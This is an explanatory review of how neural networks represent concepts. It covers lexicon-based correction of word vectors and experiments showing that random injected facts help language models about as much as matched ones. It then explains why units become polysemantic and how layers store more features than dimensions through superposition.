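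With every constraint that mentioned a test word deleted, the network still raised GloVe's SimLex correlation from 0.41 to 0.60, compared with 0.69 when Attract-Repel could use those constraints. About 70% of the benefit therefore carried over to words with no lexicon entry. A linear map reached only 0.55. In a program that replaces difficult words with simpler synonyms, accuracy was 66.0% with plain GloVe, 67.6% with Attract-Repel, and 72.3% when the network extended the correction to the whole vocabulary. *Adversarial Propagation and Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer of Word Vector Specialization* (2018) extended the approach to languages that have no lexicon.

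For five words in six, the lexicon now provides training examples for a learned correction instead of specifying anything directly.

*Extrofitting* (Jo and Choi, 2018) argues that retrofitting overfits the lexicon, and proposes projecting the whole space so that synonyms move together and other words spread out. Extrofitting did better than retrofitting on MEN and WS-353, the two tests with looser notions of similarity, but worse on SimLex and RG-65, whose words are all in WordNet. Because it uses only synonyms, it does nothing to keep opposites apart. After extrofitting, "hate" ties for second among the nearest neighbours of "love", though it is not in the top ten in either the original or the retrofitted vectors.

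### Random facts do as well as true ones

Transformers compute a new vector for a word in every sentence, so correcting the embedding table directly changes only the first step. Researchers instead began supplying outside knowledge while the model processes a text. Much of it came from knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined several such models, most based on Google's BERT.

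ERNIE finds the names in a sentence, looks them up in Wikidata, and blends a vector for each one into its middle layers. KnowBERT does much the same with WordNet and Wikipedia, and trains its own component to decide which entry a word refers to. LUKE takes Wikipedia entities as extra inputs and uses attention that treats them differently from words. K-BERT adds facts to the sentence as text, in branches that can affect only the word they describe.

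These models had beaten BERT, and their designers attributed this to the knowledge. To test that claim, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a particular task) with the facts that matched each text, and then with facts drawn at random from the same source. For three of the models, they also tried random noise. The scores below are averages over five runs. All except the last row are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

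| Model and task | Plain BERT | Matched facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, types of entity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| LUKE, reading comprehension | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| KnowBERT, word senses (accuracy) | – | 69.53 | 69.25 | – |

The differences between using matched and random facts are smaller than the variation between runs. Fu and colleagues also swapped a trained ERNIE's facts for random ones at test time, which changed less than 0.4% of its answers on a task about relations between entities.

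If the facts contribute so little, something else must explain the lead over BERT. Fu and colleagues suggest that the injected material works like data augmentation, where small disturbances during training make a model less likely to memorise its examples. In ERNIE, all three kinds of injection narrowed the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, could also explain the lead, because ERNIE and LUKE had already learned from entities at that stage and swapping the facts later does not undo that learning. Fu and colleagues limit their conclusion to fine-tuning and accept that injection during pretraining has had some successes, though it takes much more computation.

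The one exception was FewRel, a test of naming the relation between two entities, where ERNIE scored 87.87 with matched facts and 85.62 with random ones. But ERNIE's entity vectors come from TransE, which trains them so that the difference between two entities' vectors is close to the vector for their relation. FewRel's answers are Wikidata relations, so the difference between the two injected vectors nearly reveals the answer. FewRel is therefore poor evidence that outside knowledge helps in general, though it does suggest that ERNIE can use an injected vector that contains the information the task requires.

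Fu and colleagues blame the size and messiness of the knowledge graphs, so they pruned them, replacing detailed facts with a short label made from an entity's name, its Wikidata type and a broader WordNet concept, such as "Grumpy Cat, cat, animal". WordNet has about 117,000 concepts, while Wikidata has more than 80 million entities. With BERT on FewRel, matched labels now scored 87.34, compared with 83.43 for random labels and 84.89 for plain BERT.

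The remedy's benefit was less clear on other tests. On the entity-type task, the matched labels were ahead by only 0.4 points. On TACRED, another test of relations, they scored 66.54 against 61.04 for random labels, but the random runs varied widely and plain BERT scored 66.00. ChatGPT answered 46 of 50 questions correctly with the labels and 44 without them. The remedy also inserts the labels into the sentence as text, so its results are not evidence for building knowledge into the vectors.

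### Recent attempts with larger models

The best recent case for vectors is *ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025). A small network turns an entity's neighbours in Wikidata into a small set of vectors, which go into a frozen language model alongside the ordinary token embeddings. Barmettler and colleagues tested the smallest version of GPT-2 on completing Wikipedia sentences about entities that the small network had not seen as subjects in training. GPT-2 named the right entity 4.7% of the time on its own, 6.6% with the Wikidata facts written out as text, and 46.7% with 15 vectors. Even a single vector gave 33.3%, and it took up far less room than the text, which averaged 130 tokens.

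The comparison with text somewhat favors the network, which had trained on millions of similar sentences, while GPT-2 was given the written facts without any such training. A larger model, LLaMA-2 7B, reached 55.3% with the facts as text. Barmettler and colleagues compared their vectors with text and with no facts, but not with vectors for the wrong entity, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the facts and how much from training the extra inputs.

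That distinction matters for G-Retriever, which gives a language model the same graph twice, as text and as a learned vector. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain et al., 2026) found that the vectors for different graphs had cosine similarities of 0.985 or more, so the model received nearly the same vector every time. Replacing a graph's vector with one computed from a different graph lowered scores by at most about a point, roughly the difference between two evaluations of the same model. A constant vector that had never depended on any graph did as well as the original or slightly better on all three benchmarks. Setting the vector to zero, however, lowered scores by about 60 to 82 points.

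The language model had evidently come to rely on the vector as a fixed instruction and on the text for facts. Removing the text lowered performance by 19 to 51 points. Di Francesco and colleagues trained vectors that did differ between graphs, but warn that this alone does not mean a model uses them.

Some such systems do use their graphs. *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a model's exact-match scores when its graph tokens were intact, shuffled or removed.

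| Dataset | Intact | Shuffled | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodReads | 76.6 | 34.2 | 9.8 |
| DBLP | 34.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| PubMed | 52.0 | 51.3 | 19.5 |
| Biomedical | 57.8 | 52.7 | 57.1 |

The model's performance clearly depended on how the tokens were arranged for GoodReads and DBLP. For PubMed, the model needed the tokens but their arrangement hardly mattered, and for the biomedical data it did almost as well without any tokens. A single average over these datasets would have hidden these differences, so it is worth running the control separately for each task.

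Lexicons have also come back into use, less prominently, as a training signal. In *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Zaki and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to imitate a larger one. They cluster the larger model's vectors for each token into a few senses, then pull the small model's representation towards the senses of the next word and its thesaurus synonyms and away from those of its antonyms. The finished model doesn't need the thesaurus. They report better results than ordinary imitation, and competitive results with half the training resources. Because the clusters come from the larger model, the gain can't be attributed to the thesaurus alone. The method is also complicated by words that span several tokens. In LLaMA's vocabulary, fewer than half of the synonym pairs consist of single-token words, so Wang and colleagues have to assemble the other words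 from pieces.

Learned vectors also still have trouble separating opposites. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) needed to group 15 million Turkish terms by meaning. They found that raising the similarity threshold often failed to keep antonyms apart, so they trained a separate classifier to recognise the relation between two words. They also had to stop chains of near-synonyms from drifting in meaning, as from "hot" to "spicy" to "pain" to "depression".

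Correcting a current embedding model directly can produce very high scores. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tests embedding models on 171,007 sets of three sentences, which a language model generated from 163 ontologies (formal descriptions of the categories in a field and how they relate). Each set contains a true statement, a paraphrase of it, and a false statement in similar words. For example, the true statement might be that a gaming account is a type of online account, and the false one that it is a type of chat account. A model passes if it places the paraphrase closer to the true statement than it places the false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best of more than 20 models scored 0.739, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored only 0.388, probably because the false statements often share more words with the original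 than the paraphrases do.

Fine-tuning a model called MPNet on these examples raised its score from 0.636 to 0.985 on ontologies it had not trained on. Babaei Giglou and colleagues then used the tuned model for practical ontology tasks, such as finding which categories are subtypes of others. On most ontologies, it found fewer of the correct pairs than it had before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the model had partly learned to recognise how the false sentences were made.

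## Why do trained networks spread a concept over many units?

Correcting word vectors with a lexicon changes the distances between words, but it doesn't make individual coordinates correspond to nameable concepts. Training seldom does either. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. Only 5,203 of the explanations, fewer than 2%, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. One possible cause is a shortage of dimensions, which forces features to share them, but networks also spread concepts over many units when they have more dimensions than they need.

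### Counting patterns

In a layer of n units that are each either on or off, a local code can distinguish n items, while a distributed code can use any of the 2ⁿ patterns of activity. With 20 units, that is 20 items against 1,048,576. Even if every item must use exactly three active units, there are 1,140 patterns.

In a local code, patterns with several units on represent sets of items. Each item has its own unit, so a layer of n units can represent any of 2ⁿ sets. A distributed code uses its patterns for single items instead, which is a better use of them if only a few items are ever present together. In a one-hot code for 100 equally common items, each unit is on 1% of the time and carries about 0.08 bits of information, whereas a unit that is on half the time carries one bit.

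Hinton and colleagues made a similar argument in 1986 about continuous quantities, such as the position of a dot in a square. With 100 units, a local code can divide the square into a 10-by-10 grid, which distinguishes 10 positions along a line across it. In a distributed code, each unit can instead respond to a dot anywhere inside a circle, where the circles overlap and have randomly scattered centres. The pattern of activity changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a circle. If the square has sides of length 1 and there are n circles of radius r, a line across the square passes through about 2nr circles and crosses about 4nr boundaries. Larger circles therefore make the whole pattern more precise, even though each unit gives a vaguer indication of where the dot is. With 100 units, the pattern distinguishes about 40 positions along the line for r = 0.1 and about 80 for r = 0.2.

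Hinton and colleagues use the term coarse coding for a scheme in which each unit responds to a wide range of feature values, called its receptive field, and each value activates many units. For a feature with k parameters, accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of their receptive fields. Doubling the radius therefore multiplies accuracy by 32 when k is 6. The scheme breaks down if several features that are present together fall inside the same receptive field, so they suggest, as a rule of thumb, making the fields about as wide as the distance between such features. Coarse coding also requires similar features to have similar effects on the rest of the network, since they activate nearly the same units.

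### Learning about one ape from another

The other advantage of distributed codes is generalisation. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum w·x of its units' activations x, and training on an item with activations x adds ηx to the weights. The output for another item, with activations y, then changes by η(x·y). In a one-hot code x·y is 0, so training on one item has no effect on the others. If the two patterns overlap, part of what the network learns about the first item also applies to the second.

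Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose each ape activates two units, one that all apes share and one of its own, and all weights start at 0. Training the output for "chimpanzee" to 1 sets both of its weights to 0.5, so the output for "gorilla" rises to 0.5 as well. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, while keeping what it learned about chimpanzees, the shared weight and the output for "gorilla" both fall to 0.25. Most of the output for "chimpanzee" now comes from its own unit. A person would probably revise their beliefs similarly.

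Distributed codes also make it easier to add concepts. To add a concept that depends on six existing units, a local code would have to find a unit connected to all six, whereas a distributed code only needs a new pattern over existing units. If a million units each have random connections to ten thousand others, the chance that even one of them is connected to all six is one in a million. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, asks whether a network should set aside a neuron in advance for a concept such as a big, yellow Volkswagen.

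Overlap can also make a concept impossible to read with a weighted sum. Hinton and colleagues consider a tiny language in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. If each letter has its own unit, no weighted sum can separate the words from the non-words. The weights would have to satisfy w + i > t and l + e > t for the words, but w + e ≤ t and l + i ≤ t for the non-words, where t is a threshold that allows for the shared "g". Adding the first pair gives w + i + l + e > 2t, while adding the second gives w + i + l + e ≤ 2t, which is a contradiction. Adding a unit for "w followed by i" solves the problem. A useful distributed code therefore needs well-chosen units as well as many patterns.

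These arguments explain why a network would spread "chimpanzee" over several units, but not why it would spread "ape", which has its own unit in the onion example. Coarse coding does spread single features, but it suits quantities like position, where neighbouring values have similar effects. To explain why one unit responds to several unrelated features, we need to look at how training treats the axes.

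### Rotations that leave the loss unchanged

As with word embeddings, we can rotate any layer's output and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, provided that only linear steps lie between. If the layer computes h = Vx and the next begins by computing Wh, then for any rotation R

(WRᵀ)(RV)x = WVx,

so the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, stays the same. Adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights does not change this, because a rotation preserves that sum too.

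Plain gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, does not favour any of these solutions over the others. Rotating the starting weights in this way rotates the whole course of training with them. The starting weights are usually drawn at random with all directions equally likely, so training is equally likely to end at any rotated version of a solution, and almost none of those versions puts one concept on each axis. In a space of 1,280 dimensions, a feature of length 1 would typically have a component of about 1/√1280, or 0.03, along each axis.

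ReLU and other functions that act on each unit separately remove this freedom and give the layer a privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested whether such functions determine where activations end up. It used new activation functions that single out directions other than the usual axes. After training, the activations clustered around those directions instead of the axes.

Most networks use the ordinary kind of activation function, so some of their concepts should lie closer to the axes than chance would predict. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection* on AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognise 205 types of scene. They examined the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, using images in which people had labelled the areas showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the areas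 where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They called the unit a detector for a concept if the overlap between the marked areas and the areas labelled with that concept was more than 4% of their combined area.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 activations and repeated the count. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and by less under partial rotations. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could have undone it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reports a significant drop for a second network.

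A 4% overlap is a lenient standard, but Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks did not depend on it. Among the units in this layer that people could interpret, human raters accepted the method's labels for 71%, compared with 91% for labels written by people. The rotation test is therefore good evidence that training aligned many nameable concepts with single units. It also shows that a network can classify images equally well without this alignment.

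### How Adam makes the axes matter

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the axes of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, were special. No elementwise function acts on the residual stream, so its axes should not be special. But in a typical layer of a language model with 200 million parameters, 20–60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took values above 6 or below −6, far in the tails of the distribution.

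They measured this unevenness with kurtosis, which is 3 for values drawn from a bell curve and higher when a few values, the outliers, are much larger than the rest. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the same activations brought it to almost exactly 3. Replacing the normalisation step, the one notable part of the model's forward computation that depended on the axes, did not remove the outliers. They also trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original and its stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the outliers reappeared in the axes the layers used for their own computation. Having ruled out these other explanations, they provisionally attributed the outliers to the optimiser, Adam.

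Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, this moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. Suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves that way, while Adam moves along (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same direction becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again moves along (1, 1) in the new coordinates, which is (1.41, 0) in the old ones. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, whereas gradient descent would take the same step in both cases.

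In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with gradient descent. Adam needed about one-sixteenth as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) used Adam but calculated its running averages in different axes from the weights, which effectively eliminated the outliers.

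The effect also appears inside attention. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers to do addition modulo 47. The two networks in each pair initially computed exactly the same function, but one had rotated query and key weights. With Adam, their outputs diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as much as the outputs of two networks whose weights differed only by tiny noise. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights were 56% apart. With gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the pairs that differed only by noise.

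Adam seems to benefit from the usual axes, since *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam performed worse when the whole parameter space was rotated. But none of these experiments shows that Adam puts one concept on each axis. Kurtosis measures whether some coordinates are unusually large, but a large coordinate can still be polysemantic. Caples and Neuhaus mention only early evidence that learned features line up with the outlier coordinates.

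### Accidents of training

A unit can also end up representing two unrelated features by chance. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity and show that it can happen even when there are enough units for every feature.

One explanation starts from the random weights that a network has before training, which by chance make each feature activate one unit more strongly than the others. If training penalises the sum of the absolute values of the activations, the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, while learning strengthens each weight in proportion to its size. For each feature, the largest weight therefore tends to grow while the others shrink to zero. If "dog" and "aeroplane" happen to start with the same strongest unit, that unit may end up representing both while other units go unused.

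With n features and m units, any two features have a 1/m chance of sharing their strongest unit, so about n²/(2m) of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs should collide by accident. In the toy network that Lecomte and colleagues studied, a shared unit does no harm if one feature drives it up and the other drives it down. If "dog" and "aeroplane" share a unit in this way, a dog sets the unit to 1, so the output for "dog" is 1. The output for "aeroplane" would be −1, but a final ReLU turns it into 0, which is correct. Half of the collisions are harmless in this way, so about n²/(4m) should survive training. For 256 features, that is 64 collisions with 256 units and 4 with 4,096 units, and the trained networks fitted the estimate fairly well. The expected number falls below one only with more than 16,384 units, or 64 for every feature.

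The result depends on training data in which each input contains only one feature. If a dog and an aeroplane appeared together, their effects on the shared unit would cancel and the network would detect neither, so training would favour separating them. The mechanism is therefore most plausible for features that rarely occur together. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the activations can also cause incidental polysemanticity, but they leave open how much polysemanticity in full-sized networks is avoidable.

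Some of the apparent spread may also come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined language-model neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. Among inputs containing words with several meanings, about 57% of the pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form. Such a neuron may be responding to the word "bank", for example, rather than to two unrelated concepts.

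### Raising and lowering selectivity

If training leaves some units with clear meanings and others without, it is natural to ask whether the clear ones help. Removing them from a finished network is a poor test, because another unit may do the same job and because the network was trained with them in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image with

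SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for goldfish and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos then subtracted α times the network's average score from the loss, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

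In ResNet18, trained on a set of small photographs called Tiny ImageNet, the results were as follows.

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary training |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value of α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. Penalising selectivity did not help every network. In ResNet20, trained on the simpler CIFAR10 images, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In a third network, VGG16, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about one point.

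The penalty might only have rotated the networks' selective directions away from the axes. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures of units and found that these became less selective as the penalty increased. They also compared the networks using a measure that ignores rotations. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate their representations.

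The experiment shows that these networks do not need units that stand for the classes they predict. They may still need units with clear meanings, because a unit can have a clear meaning without favouring a class. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) notes that many early neurons in InceptionV1, another image classifier, detect curves. A curve detector would respond to cups, wheels and snails, so it would have low class selectivity even though it represents a single feature. Forcing early units to favour one class could make them worse at detecting such shapes, which might explain some of the lost accuracy. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since applying the reward or penalty to only the first or last three layers gave qualitatively similar results.

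Leavitt and Morcos caution that they tested only image classifiers. Even so, their results give little support to the idea that networks would classify better if each unit stood for a class.

### When local codes work better

Brains also contain some very selective neurons. In 1969, Gross and colleagues found one in a macaque's visual cortex that responded to images of hands. Dozens of studies have since reported similar cells in the cortex and hippocampus. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) ask what such concept cells could be for.

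The overlap x·y between two representations lets a network apply a fact it learned about chimpanzees to gorillas, but it also lets new learning overwrite old. David Marr proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus, which has to store new memories quickly, uses separate units for different memories, so that learning one has little effect on the others.

Bowers and colleagues propose a different reason for selective codes in the cortex, which has to hold several things in memory at once. Suppose four words have the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Adding the first two gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does adding the last two, so the sum doesn't identify which pair is active. This is called the superposition catastrophe, where "superposition" means activating several patterns together, not storing more features than dimensions. With one unit per word, the two pairs would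 produce different sums. In the same group's earlier paper, *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), a network trained to hold several words at once learned selective codes without anyone specifying them.

The 2015 experiment by Bowers and colleagues tested recall of new words because the usual objection to local codes is that they cannot generalise. A network with 200 hidden units received a list of words one at a time and had to repeat them in order. Each word combined one of 10 opening sounds, one of 10 vowels and one of 10 endings, which gives 1,000 possible words. They trained one version on 30 words and another on 300, until each recalled lists of six familiar words about half the time. The version trained on 30 words failed almost completely on new words, while the one trained on 300 did very well. They then examined the hidden units, removed them one at a time,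 and found that the network had learned local codes when it succeeded. Earlier models of the same task also fitted this pattern.

This is a counterexample to the idea that generalisation requires distributed codes, but it depends on what counts as an item. The network cannot have learned a dedicated unit for a word it had never encountered, so the units that helped with new words presumably stood for parts of words, such as letters. Each word was then still a pattern over several units, much like the apes in the onion example. The network's design may also have encouraged units for parts of words, because the input and output layers already had one unit per sound.

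Hinton and colleagues described much the same problem in 1986. If one group of units represents a dot's horizontal position and another its vertical position, two dots activate two units in each group, and nothing indicates which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. Both sides thus expect more selective units when many items must share one vector. A transformer eases the problem by keeping a separate vector for each token.

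### Distributed codes without superposition

A network can have polysemantic units even when it has enough dimensions for all its features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic. The features' directions stay at right angles, so the features do not interfere with one another.

Useful computation can mix concepts too. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

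xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4,

which calls for units that respond to x + y and x − y. Someone who tested how each unit responds to x and y would conclude that it mixes two unrelated inputs, although two dimensions are enough for both. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that a network with four hidden neurons learned roughly this solution. Its author has no comparable demonstration in a full-sized model, and thinks that superposition probably does cause a substantial share of the polysemanticity seen in practice.

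Incidental collisions are harder to undo than a rotation. If "dog" and "aeroplane" lie at opposite ends of one line, they will still be opposite each other after any rotation. Moving one of them to an unused dimension requires changing the weights, and when features outnumber dimensions, there may be no unused dimension left.

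## How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to one another. If a layer has more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of the features that overlap with it. Researchers call this interference. The harm it does depends on how often overlapping features are active together and on how the next layer reads them.

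### Two features in one dimension

Like the unit that "dog" and "aeroplane" shared, a single number can store two features, one that raises it and one that lowers it. If f₁ and f₂ are each 0 or 1, the number is h = f₁ − f₂, and the next layer can read the features with ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
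| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. If each feature is independently active with probability p = 0.01, both are active with probability p² = 0.0001. The squared error, summed over both features, then averages 2p², or 0.0002. Storing f₁ alone and always reading f₂ as 0 would give an average error of p, or 0.01, fifty times as much.

Shi and colleagues use this example to show that the result depends on how f₁ is read from h. The best linear estimate of f₁ is h/2 + p. This is about ½ when only f₁ is active and about −½ when only f₂ is, so it misses by about ½ either way. Half of each feature's variance remains unexplained, however rare the features become. With ReLU, the unexplained share is p/(1 − p), or about 1% here. A linear probe that only classifies f₁ as present or absent also does well, because comparing h with a threshold of 0.5 is nonlinear.

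### A network that has to compress its input

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such codes. Their toy network receives a list x of m features. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and b is a list of offsets, or biases. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i counts. Because the researchers generate the features themselves, they know exactly what the network ought to represent, which nobody knows for a language model.

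Without the final ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss is then roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. The best solution represents the d most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest.

The ReLU prevents some interference from causing error. If feature i is active at full strength and the others are 0, its contribution to the error on feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap therefore adds no error when bⱼ is zero or below, and a slightly negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap. Inputs with several active features still cause errors, but such inputs are rare when features are sparse. Making every feature half as common halves the expected error from dropping one, while pairs of features are active together only a quarter as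 often.

With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the trained network stored more features as they became sparser. When all five were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the others. When each was 0 in 80% of inputs, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

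The pentagon needs the bias as well as the ReLU. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart (cosine 0.31), and the others are 144 degrees apart (cosine −0.81). If the vectors have length 1 and one feature is fully active, the five readings before the bias are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 would remove the two small positive ones but also reduce the correct reading to 0.69. Lengthening the vectors to 1.20 and using a bias of −0.45 makes the correct reading 1 and the others 0. A feature at half strength then reads as 0.28 instead of 0.5, so this code makes errors even when only one feature is active.

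### When sharing a dimension pays

To separate the effects of sparsity and importance, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. Each network either dropped one feature or stored both in opposite directions, and the best arrangement changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied. They call this a phase change because the best arrangement switches where the loss curves of two arrangements cross.

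The on/off example has such a crossing. If the second feature has importance I, dropping it gives a loss of Ip and sharing the dimension gives a loss of (1 + I)p², so sharing is better when p is below I/(1 + I). This threshold is 1/2 for equally important features and 1/11 for I = 0.1. If the second feature is ten times as important as the first, dropping the first is better unless p is below 1/11. Superposition thus suits features that are rare and of comparable importance.

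The exact boundaries depend on the model. Shi and colleagues note that Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case without biases and found another regime, in which the weights of two important, common features can point the same way, so the network doesn't distinguish them.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features separated into small groups. Each group formed a regular shape and lay at right angles to the other groups. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature received with

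Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Many of the trained features clustered at the following values.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
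| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In the triangle, the directions are 120 degrees apart and every overlap is negative, so the ReLU recovers a single active feature exactly. But if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and h is 0, the same as when none is active, so no readout of h can distinguish the two cases.

Correlations between features changed the arrangement. Features that always occurred together were represented at right angles if there was room, and otherwise side by side or merged. Features that never occurred together were represented in opposite directions, where they did not interfere with each other.

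Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly a peculiarity of their model. Shi and colleagues report that a similar model with a different loss tends to form one large group instead. The general trade-off between representing more features and having more interference seems more likely than the pentagons to carry over to real networks.

Elhage and colleagues also added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which gave it a privileged basis. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were active at least half the time. When they were active 5–8% of the time, the network represented eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% or less, each feature had its own pair of neurons, using all ten possible pairs. A shortage of dimensions can therefore produce polysemantic units, as can the rotations and accidents of training described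 earlier.

### How capacity grows with width

The toy networks are too small to show how many features a wide layer could hold. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study this question mathematically in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They assume that at most k of m possible features are active at once, each with a value between −1 and 1, and that the layer stores them as a weighted sum of directions in d dimensions. They ask how large d must be for a reader to recover every feature to within a fixed error, whichever features are active.

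If the reader can use any method, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Of all the lists of feature values that could have produced h, the reader picks the one with the smallest total absolute value. This requires solving an optimisation problem for each input, which is far more computation than one layer of a network performs.

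A linear reader reads each feature by taking a single dot product of h with a fixed vector. Garg and colleagues prove that order k² log m dimensions are sufficient for such a reader, and that order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows almost as the square of k, the number of active features, rather than in proportion to it.

The proof that k² log m is enough also shows why approximate orthogonality suffices. Give each feature a direction aᵢ of length 1 and read it by taking the dot product of h with aᵢ. If zⱼ is the value of feature j, the reading is

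aᵢ·h = zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ).

At most k terms in the sum are not zero, so if no two directions have a dot product larger than ε/k in absolute value, the total interference is at most ε. Such directions are easy to find. If each coordinate is randomly 1/√d or −1/√d, the chance that two directions have a dot product larger than μ in absolute value is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so at least one choice of directions keeps every pair within μ once d reaches 4 ln(m)/μ². Here are the values this formula gives for a maximum error of ½, the threshold for telling 0 from 1.

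| Possible features | Active at once | Sufficient dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 221 |
| 1 million | 10 | 22,000 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 33,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | 2.2 million |

Multiplying the number of possible features by a thousand increases the number of dimensions needed by only half, whereas multiplying the number of active features by ten increases it a hundredfold. The last row is worse than giving each feature its own axis, which would fit a million features into a million dimensions with no interference.

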